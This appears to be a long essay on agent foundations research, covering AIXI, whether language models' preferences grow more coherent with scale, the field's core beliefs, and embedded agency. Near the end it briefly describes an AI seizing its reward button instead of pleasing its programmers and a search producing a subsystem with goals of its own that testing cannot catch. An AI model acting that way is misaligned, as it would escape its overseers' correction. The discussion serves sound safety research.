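*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, to define a single agent with no parameters to adjust. Decision theory specifies what an agent should do when it knows how likely each outcome is. Solomonoff's theory predicts how a sequence will continue when the probabilities are unknown.

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can by the last cycle, m. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each possible history a weight:

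w(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which T(q, a₁ … aₘ) = o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ

T is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program q represents one hypothesis about how the environment responds to the agent, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum covers the programs that would produce these observations and rewards given these actions. A 20-bit program contributes 2^(−20) and a 30-bit program contributes 2^(−30), which is 1,024 times less, so the agent gives most of its weight to the simplest hypotheses that fit.

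The agent then chooses its action:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

The brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what varies at each step, and the formula is easiest to read from the right. The agent takes one possible complete history, adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last, and multiplies the total by the history's weight. For the last cycle, it adds these products over everything it might observe, Σ(oₘrₘ), and picks the action with the largest sum, max(aₘ). It repeats this for each earlier cycle back to the present one, where argmax returns the action itself. Observations from before cycle k are already known, so any program that contradicts them drops out. This is the expected utility formula with total reward in place of U and w in place of P. The weights don't add up to 1 as probabilities do, but dividing them all by the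 same number would not change the choice.

Suppose a button has given a reward of 1 on each of 49 presses, one cycle remains, and only two programs are consistent with this history. A 20-bit program gives 1 on every press. A 30-bit program gives 1 until the fiftieth press, which gives −100. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the fiftieth press has an expected reward of (1,024 × 1 − 1 × 100) / 1,025, or about 0.90, and the agent presses. If the penalty were 2,000, the expected reward would be about −0.95, and the agent would not press.

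Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. "Unbiased" needs qualifying, because the weights depend on the programming language that T uses, and a contrived language could give an absurd hypothesis a very short program.

Nobody can build AIXI, because computing its weights means finding out which programs eventually print a given history, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) describes a version that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps. Hutter showed that this version outperforms any other agent with the same limits, but its computation time is on the order of t × 2^l. With l at only 300 bits, less than a line of text, 2^l is about 10^90, more than the number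 of atoms in the observable universe. AIXI also models the world as if it were not part of it, a defect that the field's work on embedded agency tries to fix.

AIXI can still serve as a starting point. Newton began with one planet circling a fixed sun. His own third law implies that the sun must move too, but he used the model because he knew how to correct it.

### Three readings of one phrase

Writers on AI risk often treat advanced AI as an expected-utility agent, and the phrase can mean three things:

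1. *The literal reading.* Advanced AI systems are expected-utility agents.
2. *The trend reading.* AI systems come closer to being expected-utility agents as they grow more capable.
3. *The usefulness reading.* Reasoning about expected-utility agents teaches us something about advanced AI, whether or not any system is one.

The trend reading states the bridge claim as a matter of degree, and most of the classic texts rely on it. In the talk that Self-Aware Systems published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro imagines a chess program whose makers also want it to play checkers. The program must now decide how much each game matters, and a utility function is a way to record the answer. He expects self-improving systems to want this kind of clarity about their goals, but his argument does not require any existing program to have it.

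Yudkowsky's fullest statement is an article on Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He argues that strong and general optimization should remove any behaviour that is visibly worse than an available alternative, so people should not expect to be able to predict any particular violation of coherence by an agent optimized in this way. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that got its power by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous hardware, which might never have gone through such optimization. He gave a 75% probability that the agents that matter will have gone through it.

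Soares relies on different readings in different places. His 2014 technical agenda with Fallenstein starts from the obvious recipe for an ideal agent: write down a utility function and do whatever has the highest expected utility. It then lists questions the recipe leaves open, such as which possible worlds the agent should consider. Those questions make sense even if nobody builds a maximizer, so the agenda depends only on the usefulness reading. When Soares persuaded Wentworth that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, he was supporting the trend reading, because the point matters for AI only if capable systems get rid of such strategies.

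None of the three depends on the literal reading. The usefulness reading requires less than the trend reading, but its weakness is that nobody can say how inaccurate the ideal is. Newton could calculate how far the sun moves and how much error came from treating it as fixed. There is no comparable estimate of how far a real AI system departs from AIXI, so nobody knows which conclusions about the ideal would still hold after correcting for the difference.

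### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

For years the trend reading had no systems to face, since no existing AI had opinions about more than one kind of outcome. Large language models changed that. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked which state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

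P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the formula predicts that the language model will choose x about 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts choices between pairs that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the more the language model's choices resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

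The fit and the transitivity of preferences both improved steadily with scale. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic in the largest models. As models grew, the value they put on a lottery also came closer to the average value of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

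These results support the trend reading more directly than any earlier evidence, but one finding from the same study counts against it. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum up to five years later, and found that larger models discount the future along a hyperbola, as people do. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preferences as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum n months away by 1 + n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, which it values at $750. But it prefers $1,500 in thirteen months, which it values at $107, to $1,000 in twelve, which it values at $77. A year later it will change its mind, and a trader who knows this can charge it for each switch. Mazeika and colleagues present the hyperbola as a sign that models give considerable weight to the long term. But hyperbolic discounting also violates coherence over time, and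 the hyperbola fits better as models grow. A language model that answers one question and stops never reaches the later choice, so the violation does not yet harm it.

The forced choice also fails to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, which would take a test with one option slightly improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran almost this test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying a single feature. After an audit, they kept 100 of these sets. They then had models choose between every version and 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model has coherent values, making an outcome more desirable should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same statement.

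Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves rose without a dip. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a model not trained as an assistant, and the highest was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Model size did not explain the differences. With reasoning off, the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning on, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate large ones may make the small ones more consistent, which would confound any comparison by size.

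A defender would normally reply that the experimenters had misdescribed the model's preferences, and that the model never preferred the fifth rung to the fourth. Ajayi and colleagues countered this by asking the models to compare the rungs of each ladder directly. The models' answers matched the intended order 97.3% of the time.

The measure is still a poor guide to how much incoherence there is. A whole curve can fail because of one lost comparison in twenty, and most curves did rise overall. A flat curve also passes, so a model that ignored the rungs and always chose the ladder would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the best score and a nearly flat average curve. An agent with preferential gaps would pass too, which seems right, since Thornley showed that such an agent can avoid sure losses.

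*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different weakness of Mazeika's study, in which the models' choices had no consequences for them. Wang and colleagues made 20 models pick one of two tasks and then do it. In one experiment the tasks were questions to answer, mostly from Quora, and preference cycles became rarer as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models, however, tend to choose an option because it comes first or because it comes second, which creates cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest habit, the correlation weakened only to −0.60 for questions, but it was just −0.25 in a second experiment with professional tasks, which chance could easily produce. They prefer the unfiltered figures, because a preference that depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever its cause. That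 is true of the weak models, but the trend reading is about what happens as systems improve, and losing a habit of choosing by position is a small part of becoming an expected-utility agent.

Other studies find both consistency and variation in models' answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports, from 150,000 queries, that answers swing widely when a question is repeated, though the results for advanced models cluster around a narrow core. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collects evidence that answers also shift with prompt language, response format and question order, all of which Mazeika's fitted curves treat as random variation.

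A coherent ranking need not guide what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which winning would lead the sponsor to fund a particular outcome. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Their work got worse when success was tied to an obviously harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman measured effort on short writing tasks, so a model might still act on its ranking when it has to choose between actions. But a ranking that appears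 only when someone asks for it is much weaker than the expected-utility agent's single utility function, which governs everything the agent does.

### Do errors become less systematic?

Writers on AI risk worry most about a machine that pursues a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of what models get wrong has that character. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

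Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. They measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and AI safety questions, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI and the open-weight Qwen3 family.

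Errors became less systematic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied more. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an optimizer step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

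The ratio is easy to misread because it can rise when a model improves. If one model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and a better one has 0.01 and 0.005, error-incoherence is 10% for the first and 33% for the better one. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argued that a system with almost no errors could score as highly incoherent, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. He also pointed out that in most of the experiments with increasing size, errors became more systematic or stayed as they were. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

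*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result about length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one can reach any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models.

Even if the result stands, it does not bear on coherence in the theorem's sense. An ideal agent that must choose between two equally likely answers loses nothing by tossing a coin, and its errors would then be partly variance. The study is more direct evidence against an idea that often accompanies the idealization, that of a machine that holds one goal steadily through a long task. But the frontier models it tested date from 2025, and developers have since trained models for much longer tasks, which require some of that steadiness.

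### Where the blame goes

Anyone who wants to keep the idealization can answer each of these findings without revising it. They can say that the ladders dip because the models are immature, that prizes fail to motivate the models because a chatbot's stated wishes are not its goals, and that errors scatter because the models cannot yet manage long tasks. These replies are the negative heuristic in practice, and each is a version of the claim that current systems are the wrong place to test the idealization.

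In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, one reason Altair gives for running no experiments is that powerful agents don't exist yet and existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He wasn't answering any particular finding, and he welcomes experiments on current models in other branches of AI safety, but the same reason could be used to dismiss any finding.

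There is a respectable case for theorizing about agents without experiments. Altair compares his work to the theory of computation, which Turing developed in 1936 without running any and before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. On this view, researchers already have the information they need about agents, from their own lives and from the mathematics of learning, but don't yet understand it. A theory may also apply only within a certain domain, in which case a test outside that domain proves nothing about it.

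A commenter on the essay argues the opposing case at length. Researchers have two kinds of partly agentic system to study, people and language models, and language models are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agents explains neither, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems, which it is meant for and which may be just as untidy. How far a given system behaves like an agent is also an empirical question, which Altair could not settle by thinking about what he already knows.

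By Lakatos's standard, an excuse for an anomaly is legitimate if it predicts something new. Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus's orbit by an unseen planet met this standard because it predicted where Galle could find the planet. When combined with the trend reading, "These models are not capable enough" similarly implies that each new generation will violate coherence less often than the last. Omohundro and Yudkowsky committed themselves to that prediction before any language model existed to test it on. The record since 2025 is mixed. Cycles have become rarer with scale, but the ladders show no such trend, and hyperbolic discounting trends in the opposite direction. The successes also have a rival explanation, that larger models more faithfully reproduce the fairly consistent opinions in their training text.

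Without the trend, the excuse has no consequences that anybody could check, and it resembles Gosse's ready-made fossils. It also rules out favourable evidence, which its users don't always accept. If current models are too unlike future agents for their incoherence to matter, their coherence doesn't matter either, so nobody who uses the excuse can cite Mazeika's results in support. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a post about the values such tests reveal in chatbots, is more consistent and sets aside both the favourable and the unfavourable findings as a distraction from future systems capable of taking over.

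The idealization therefore fails as a hard core on each reading. Nobody defends the literal reading. The trend reading fails the exit test, as the bridge claim does. No experiment can refute the usefulness reading, because it rules nothing out. Treating neural networks as the core of a research programme about the brain had the same problem. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* nevertheless rejects the usefulness reading, arguing that powerful systems will be of a different type and that most safety work on strongly coherent agents, including decision theory, will not apply to them.

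Researchers can easily describe results that would count against the trend reading, provided they fix the test before they see the data. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) supplies a suitable criterion in its test of seven moral principles. A model has a single ranking if, for every pair, it picks the higher-ranked principle with at least some chosen probability, such as one half. If violations of such a criterion stayed level over several generations while models took on increasingly long tasks, limited capability would no longer plausibly explain the violations.

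Yudkowsky's version can be tested more directly. Someone would have to predict a specific violation that sets back a heavily optimized system's own goals, and then find it again after the developers had every opportunity to remove it. An agent that runs for months and discounts hyperbolically would be a natural place to look. Thornley's proposal for AI that accepts shutdown could provide another test. If developers trained preferential gaps into a system, and the gaps persisted through further training while the system remained as capable as its competitors, that system would be a working counterexample.

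## Could the hard core be something broader than expected utility?

Thornley and Petersen deny that capable agents must have utility functions, yet they work on the field's problems and its other members treat them as colleagues. The field's hard core is therefore probably broader than expected utility. Two beliefs are plausible candidates. The *simple-laws belief* is that agency has simple general laws that hold whatever the agent is made of. The *understanding-first belief* is that people must understand agency before anyone builds powerful AI systems. Many researchers hold both, but neither implies the other. Someone could think that simple laws exist but engineers don't need to know them, or that engineers need to understand agency even though it has no simple laws.

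### The simple-laws belief

Altair relies on this belief in *Agent foundations* when he calls agency "substrate-independent", meaning it is the same phenomenon in neurons as in silicon. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, named the attitude "realism about rationality" and criticized it. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on the researcher Issa Rice's wiki, quotes his short definition, that intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of evolutionary fitness, but they have no short equation that gives an organism's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence resembles fitness, since brains and neural networks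 are messy. He thought realists would naturally believe in an ideal decision theory and would think contradictory preferences very bad even in an agent that never loses anything by them. He also traced much of his scepticism about agent foundations to his doubts about realism.

Defenders replied that a simple theory need not give a simple description of each case. No short equation describes the coastline of Africa, but fairly simple physics explains what sorts of continent a planet can have. A theory of agents could likewise be simple even though every brain is complicated. Sceptics answered that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The method students learn for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps and can be described in a sentence. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about n^2.81 steps but needs a page of description, and later methods with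 exponents below 2.4 are much harder to describe. If reasoning is like this, the best reasoners have no simple description. Defenders replied that there would still be a theory of how performance depends on complexity.

Ngo now endorses something close to the view he criticized. He argues that a subject without a simple theory is hard to distinguish from one whose simple theory nobody has found. People who expected no simple theory would have been wrong about living things before Darwin and about calculation before Turing. A comment on Altair's essay objects that people remember the ideas that turned out to have elegant theories and forget the rest, so computation may be a rare case. Neither side has counted the failures, and it would be hard to decide what to count. Ngo's position is best understood as a bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

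### Which belief do the arguments for the work need?

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected four arguments that people had given for this research, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent designs" at the time. They found that advocates sometimes used more than one argument or left it unclear which they meant.

| Argument | Claim | Needs simple laws? | Needs understanding first? |
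|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research does some good for AI safety | No | No |
| Deconfusion | Nobody can align advanced AI while confused about what agents are | No | Yes |
| Precise specification | A precise theory will let people build a safe agent from the ground up | For at least one design | Yes |
| Prediction | A precise theory will let people predict roughly what any agent will do | For every agent | Yes |

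Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build further theories on it. Their example is economists' attempt to derive markets from personal preferences, and inflation and recessions from markets. An imprecise theory works more like an analogy, which helps with the case at hand but can't be built on. Precise specification requires a precise theory of one kind of agent, which designers can choose because they understand it, but prediction requires a theory that covers whatever agents people build, including neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow.

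MIRI's researchers mostly relied on deconfusion. Demski, for example, wrote in 2018 that he did not think there was "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while he was. Two years later he said he expected that people would at some point be able to build agents from the ground up. These statements are compatible, since there may be several good designs for an agent and no fact about which is truly rational. Wentworth is the only researcher Rice and Manheim found who endorsed the prediction argument. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the laws governing single particles but lets physicists calculate the behaviour of a gas.

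The critics divide along the same lines. Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build on, and Paul Christiano, who had written several early papers in the field, expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Both doubted the simple-laws belief. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI did not seem applicable to real AI systems. That objection would stand even if agency had simple laws, because engineers might be unable to use them.

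### The understanding-first belief

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who directs the field's "learning-theoretic" agenda, argues for this belief in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target that designers are unlikely to hit by accident. The second half of the argument is weaker. Dog breeders produced friendly animals for thousands of years without a theory of genetics, by keeping the dogs they liked. Kosoy would answer that experience without a theory is a poor guide to new domains and larger scales, and that breeders have never produced a dog more intelligent than themselves.

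The claim that we must understand agents before building them now also has to be separated from the claim that we must understand them before trusting them. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo observed that developers had come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He says MIRI and Christiano both thought that understanding intelligence would be useful mainly for building an aligned agent from scratch. Ngo hopes instead to use that understanding to align neural networks that others have built without it. He no longer claims that understanding must come before building, but he is more committed to agent foundations than ever.

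This belief therefore fails the exit test, at least in its original form, and so does the weaker claim about trust, though less clearly. Wei Dai, who contributed to the field's early work on decision theory, had stopped that work by 2012, partly because he feared it might speed up dangerous AI. In 2019 he still recommended such work for its incidental utility, without ranking it above other research. The belief would also make an odd hard core because it is about the order in which people should do things. It explains why researchers are in a hurry, but nobody could derive a theorem about agents from it.

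### Four departures from expected utility

If the simple-laws belief is the hard core, researchers should be able to give up parts of expected utility without leaving the programme, and four have tried to do so.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism gives up the single probability distribution. An ordinary Bayesian agent assumes that one of its hypotheses describes its environment perfectly. A real agent cannot assume this, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain things more complex than the agent. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) therefore lets a hypothesis describe only some properties of the environment, for example that every other bit is 0. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility, as if an adversary called Murphy chose the distribution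 after seeing the policy.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates such sets with an urn that holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next ball is red, and the agent's set contains every probability of red from 40% to 60%. The agent will pay at most $40 for this ticket or for a ticket on black. But it will pay $50 for a ticket whose colour depends on a fair coin, because that ticket wins half the time whatever is in the urn. This violates Independence, which implies that an agent indifferent between two tickets is also indifferent between either of them and a coin toss between them. The agent still has a utility function and ranks all its options. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule, choosing by the worst case over a convex set of probabilities, follows from natural axioms on preferences,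 as expected utility does from von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

The difficult part was learning from evidence, as an example from Diffractor shows. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the true side earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25. An agent choosing between these plans by their guaranteed reward should therefore plan to say "tails" every time. Yet once the coin lands heads, the two answers look equally good, because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

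To keep to its plan, the agent must remember how much the tails branch contributed to its average, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When it adds these amounts, saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 again, and saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore store such an offset with each set of probabilities, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds learning agents that use these pairs.

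The offset also protects the agent from the sure loss that Elga and Gustafsson constructed for agents that prefer known odds. Their construction works only against an agent that will foreseeably change its mind. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to the plan it chose at the start, and a plan that is certain to lose money never has the best worst case when the agent could refuse to trade. But the agent's choices then depend on events that can no longer happen, which Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability forbids. Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences breaks the same rule.

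Garrabrant's geometric rationality gives up Independence outright. In *Geometric Rationality is not VNM rational* (VNM is von Neumann and Morgenstern), an agent has a probability distribution over several utility functions. It calculates a lottery's expected value under each function and takes the geometric average. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two functions, one that values a city flat at 1 and a farm at 0, and one that reverses those values. The geometric average is the square root of the product of the two expected values. The flat scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does the farm, but a coin toss between them scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent would rather toss the coin than have either home for certain, which an expected-utility agent never would. Its ranking is still complete and transitive, and if it puts all its weight on one utility function, it becomes an ordinary expected-utility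 agent.

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents can drop Independence without becoming exploitable or irrational. A critic can deny that the agent has dropped it. If "the flat, after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the flat", a single utility function can represent the agent's choices. However, the same kind of redescription can make the choices of a money pump's victim count as rational, so it preserves Independence by removing its content.

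Wentworth models an agent as a committee of subagents, each of which can veto a trade. The committee's preferences are transitive but can be incomplete, and each member still maximizes its own utility. His leading example was a financial market, which is hard to exploit. Its prices depend on how wealth is spread among the traders, so no single utility function need represent its behaviour. Wentworth stopped defending incomplete preferences in 2023.

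Ngo's coalitional agency treats an agent as a coalition of parts that cooperate and compete, with no single utility function for the whole. He expects the same principles to apply to a mind, a company and a state. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and all its members maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. But a weighted sum rewards members for exaggerating how much they care. Ngo is drawing on geometric rationality to look for ways the parts could bargain instead. The parts still have beliefs and goals. So far the idea is more a direction for research than a theory. It moves furthest from expected utility and has the least mathematics to support it.

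### New programmes, a broader core, or none

One could argue that expected utility is the hard core and that these four researchers have founded new programmes. Their agents do violate the axioms, and *Theory*, the survey of AI safety research, lists Kosoy's agenda separately from agent foundations. But Wentworth would then have left the programme in 2019 and rejoined it in 2023, and nobody involved seems to have treated these as changes of programme. MIRI, which founded the field, also helped fund Kosoy's joint paper *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the framework to Newcomb's problem and related puzzles about agents whose choices others can predict, which MIRI's researchers had been trying to solve for years.

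Kosoy's attitude to expected utility also counts against this conclusion. Under the heading "Nonproblem", *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defends expected utility mainly on the grounds that it supports a large body of theory, and recommends keeping it until some concrete problem requires an alternative. Kosoy adds that infra-Bayesianism can be recast as an expected-utility game against Murphy. Researchers who protected expected utility as a hard core would not say when to replace it. Kosoy treats it as a good working model, as Lakatos's scientists treat the protective belt.

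If the simple-laws belief is the core, expected utility was the first version of a theory that researchers have been revising since. Kosoy's agenda fits this closely. It starts from AIXI and lists its problems. AIXI is uncomputable, stands outside the world it models, has no guarantee of doing well in any particular environment, can value only its own observations, and gives no account of non-ideal agents. Each repair is meant to bring a general mathematical theory of agents closer, and none casts doubt on whether such a theory is possible.

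Ngo's career provides a rough exit test for the simple-laws belief. In 2018 he rejected the belief and doubted the value of the field, but he has since accepted it and taken up the work. His opinion of expected utility cannot explain the change, because he criticized the arguments for it in 2019 and his current work on coalitions departs from it. This is only one career, and people change jobs for many reasons. Demski denies that there is a "true rationality", so he can share the belief only if it claims that a general theory of agents is possible, without claiming that exactly one such theory is correct.

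A sceptic could conclude instead that the field has no hard core yet. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a small research group in the field, states that researchers agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. In *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a colleague recalls Wentworth guessing that the field was about three paradigms away from the right one. *Something like realism about rationality* reports that people disagree even on what the dispute over realism is about.

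A paradigm, in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's sense, includes shared methods, standards and model solutions as well as claims, so it covers more than a hard core does. Kuhn also expected a mature science to have one paradigm at a time, whereas Lakatos expected rival programmes to compete. A field without a paradigm can therefore still have a hard core. A cluster of problems can't be a hard core, because problems are neither true nor false and nobody can defend them against evidence. The modest version of the simple-laws belief is a claim, and it fits the researchers' conduct better than expected utility does, but the sceptic is right that it has very little content.

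### What a broad core costs

A hard core can be broad and still guide research. Lakatos's example was the Cartesian belief that the universe is a clockwork in which bodies move only when other bodies push them. It discouraged theories in which bodies attract each other across empty space, and it encouraged hypotheses about fluids that might push the planets along their observed paths. The simple-laws belief discourages researchers from accepting that agents are merely a mess, but it gives them no guidance on whether to revise their account of probability, utility or the agent's boundaries, and it would be compatible with almost any mathematics they tried.

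Its logical form makes matters worse. The simple-laws belief is a claim that a theory exists, and no list of failed theories contradicts that, since the right one may be the next. Lakatos's scientists, by contrast, have to decide to protect their core from refutation. Newton's laws yield predictions when an astronomer adds masses and positions, but adding auxiliary hypotheses to the simple-laws belief yields none until someone adds an actual theory of agents, and then the prediction follows from that theory alone.

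Even a proof that better reasoning always requires more complicated algorithms, without limit, might not count against a broader hard core. The defenders who discussed matrix multiplication had already said they would regard such a result as part of the theory they were looking for.

One could sharpen the core by adding a principle that all four departures keep: an agent that can compare whole plans will not choose one that is worse than another by every standard the agent has. Murphy's worst case improves when every case improves, a geometric average rises when all its terms rise, and a committee or coalition has no reason to refuse what all its members prefer. The new core would exclude capable agents that knowingly settle for such plans. But it would also exclude part of the field, such as Altair's question about whether a bottle cap optimizes, because a bottle cap has no standards and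 compares no plans.

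## Does embedded agency protect the hard core or threaten it?

Researchers have known from the start that the ideal agent could not exist in the world it is supposed to act in. This is a glaring anomaly whether the hard core is the expected-utility agent or the broader belief that agency has simple laws. AIXI, for example, stands outside its environment, needs more computing power than anything inside it has, and never has to model itself. Every real agent is part of the world, smaller than it, and made of the same material.

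Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller separating her from the world, she is too small to hold an exact model of it, and events in it can alter her mind. AIXI's formula describes an agent like Alexei. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI assumes its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. If it controlled a robot arm, it would not consider that the arm might smash the computer it runs on.

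### Four problems

Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four groups but regard all four as aspects of one problem. The first is decision theory, which becomes harder when the agent's choice is just another fact about the world. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will make the same choice, and it is unclear whether each should choose as if it controlled one robot or both.

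Embedded world-models are models of a world that contains the modeller. For example, a cartographer cannot accurately map the final route of an unfinished road, however much she knows, if the builders plan to read her map and build the road somewhere else.

Robust delegation means handing a goal to a more capable successor, or becoming one, without losing the goal. AIXI's programmers might reward it by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI would then get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing them.

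Subsystem alignment concerns an agent's own parts. Evolution selected organisms for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things and use contraception. An agent that searches a large space of possible solutions may likewise find one that has goals of its own, and testing is a poor safeguard against this. Suppose we want a program that prints 1 forever, and we cannot read its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To rule these out by watching, we would have to watch for as long as the longest such delay among programs of that length, which grows with program length faster than any computable function.

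### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty with decisions appears even when the agent knows everything about its situation. Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she cares only about money. Let A be the bill she takes and U the amount she gets, so that U always equals A. She knows this, and she also knows her own program:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y".
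2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If Emmy searches for long enough, she always takes the five, although one would expect her search to fail and her to take the ten.

The explanation depends on two facts about logic. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. "If the moon is made of cheese, then 2 + 2 = 5" is therefore true. The other fact is a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof" in some system strong enough to do arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that

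if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Löb showed that a reliable system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway. It therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P, which would amount to trusting its own proofs.

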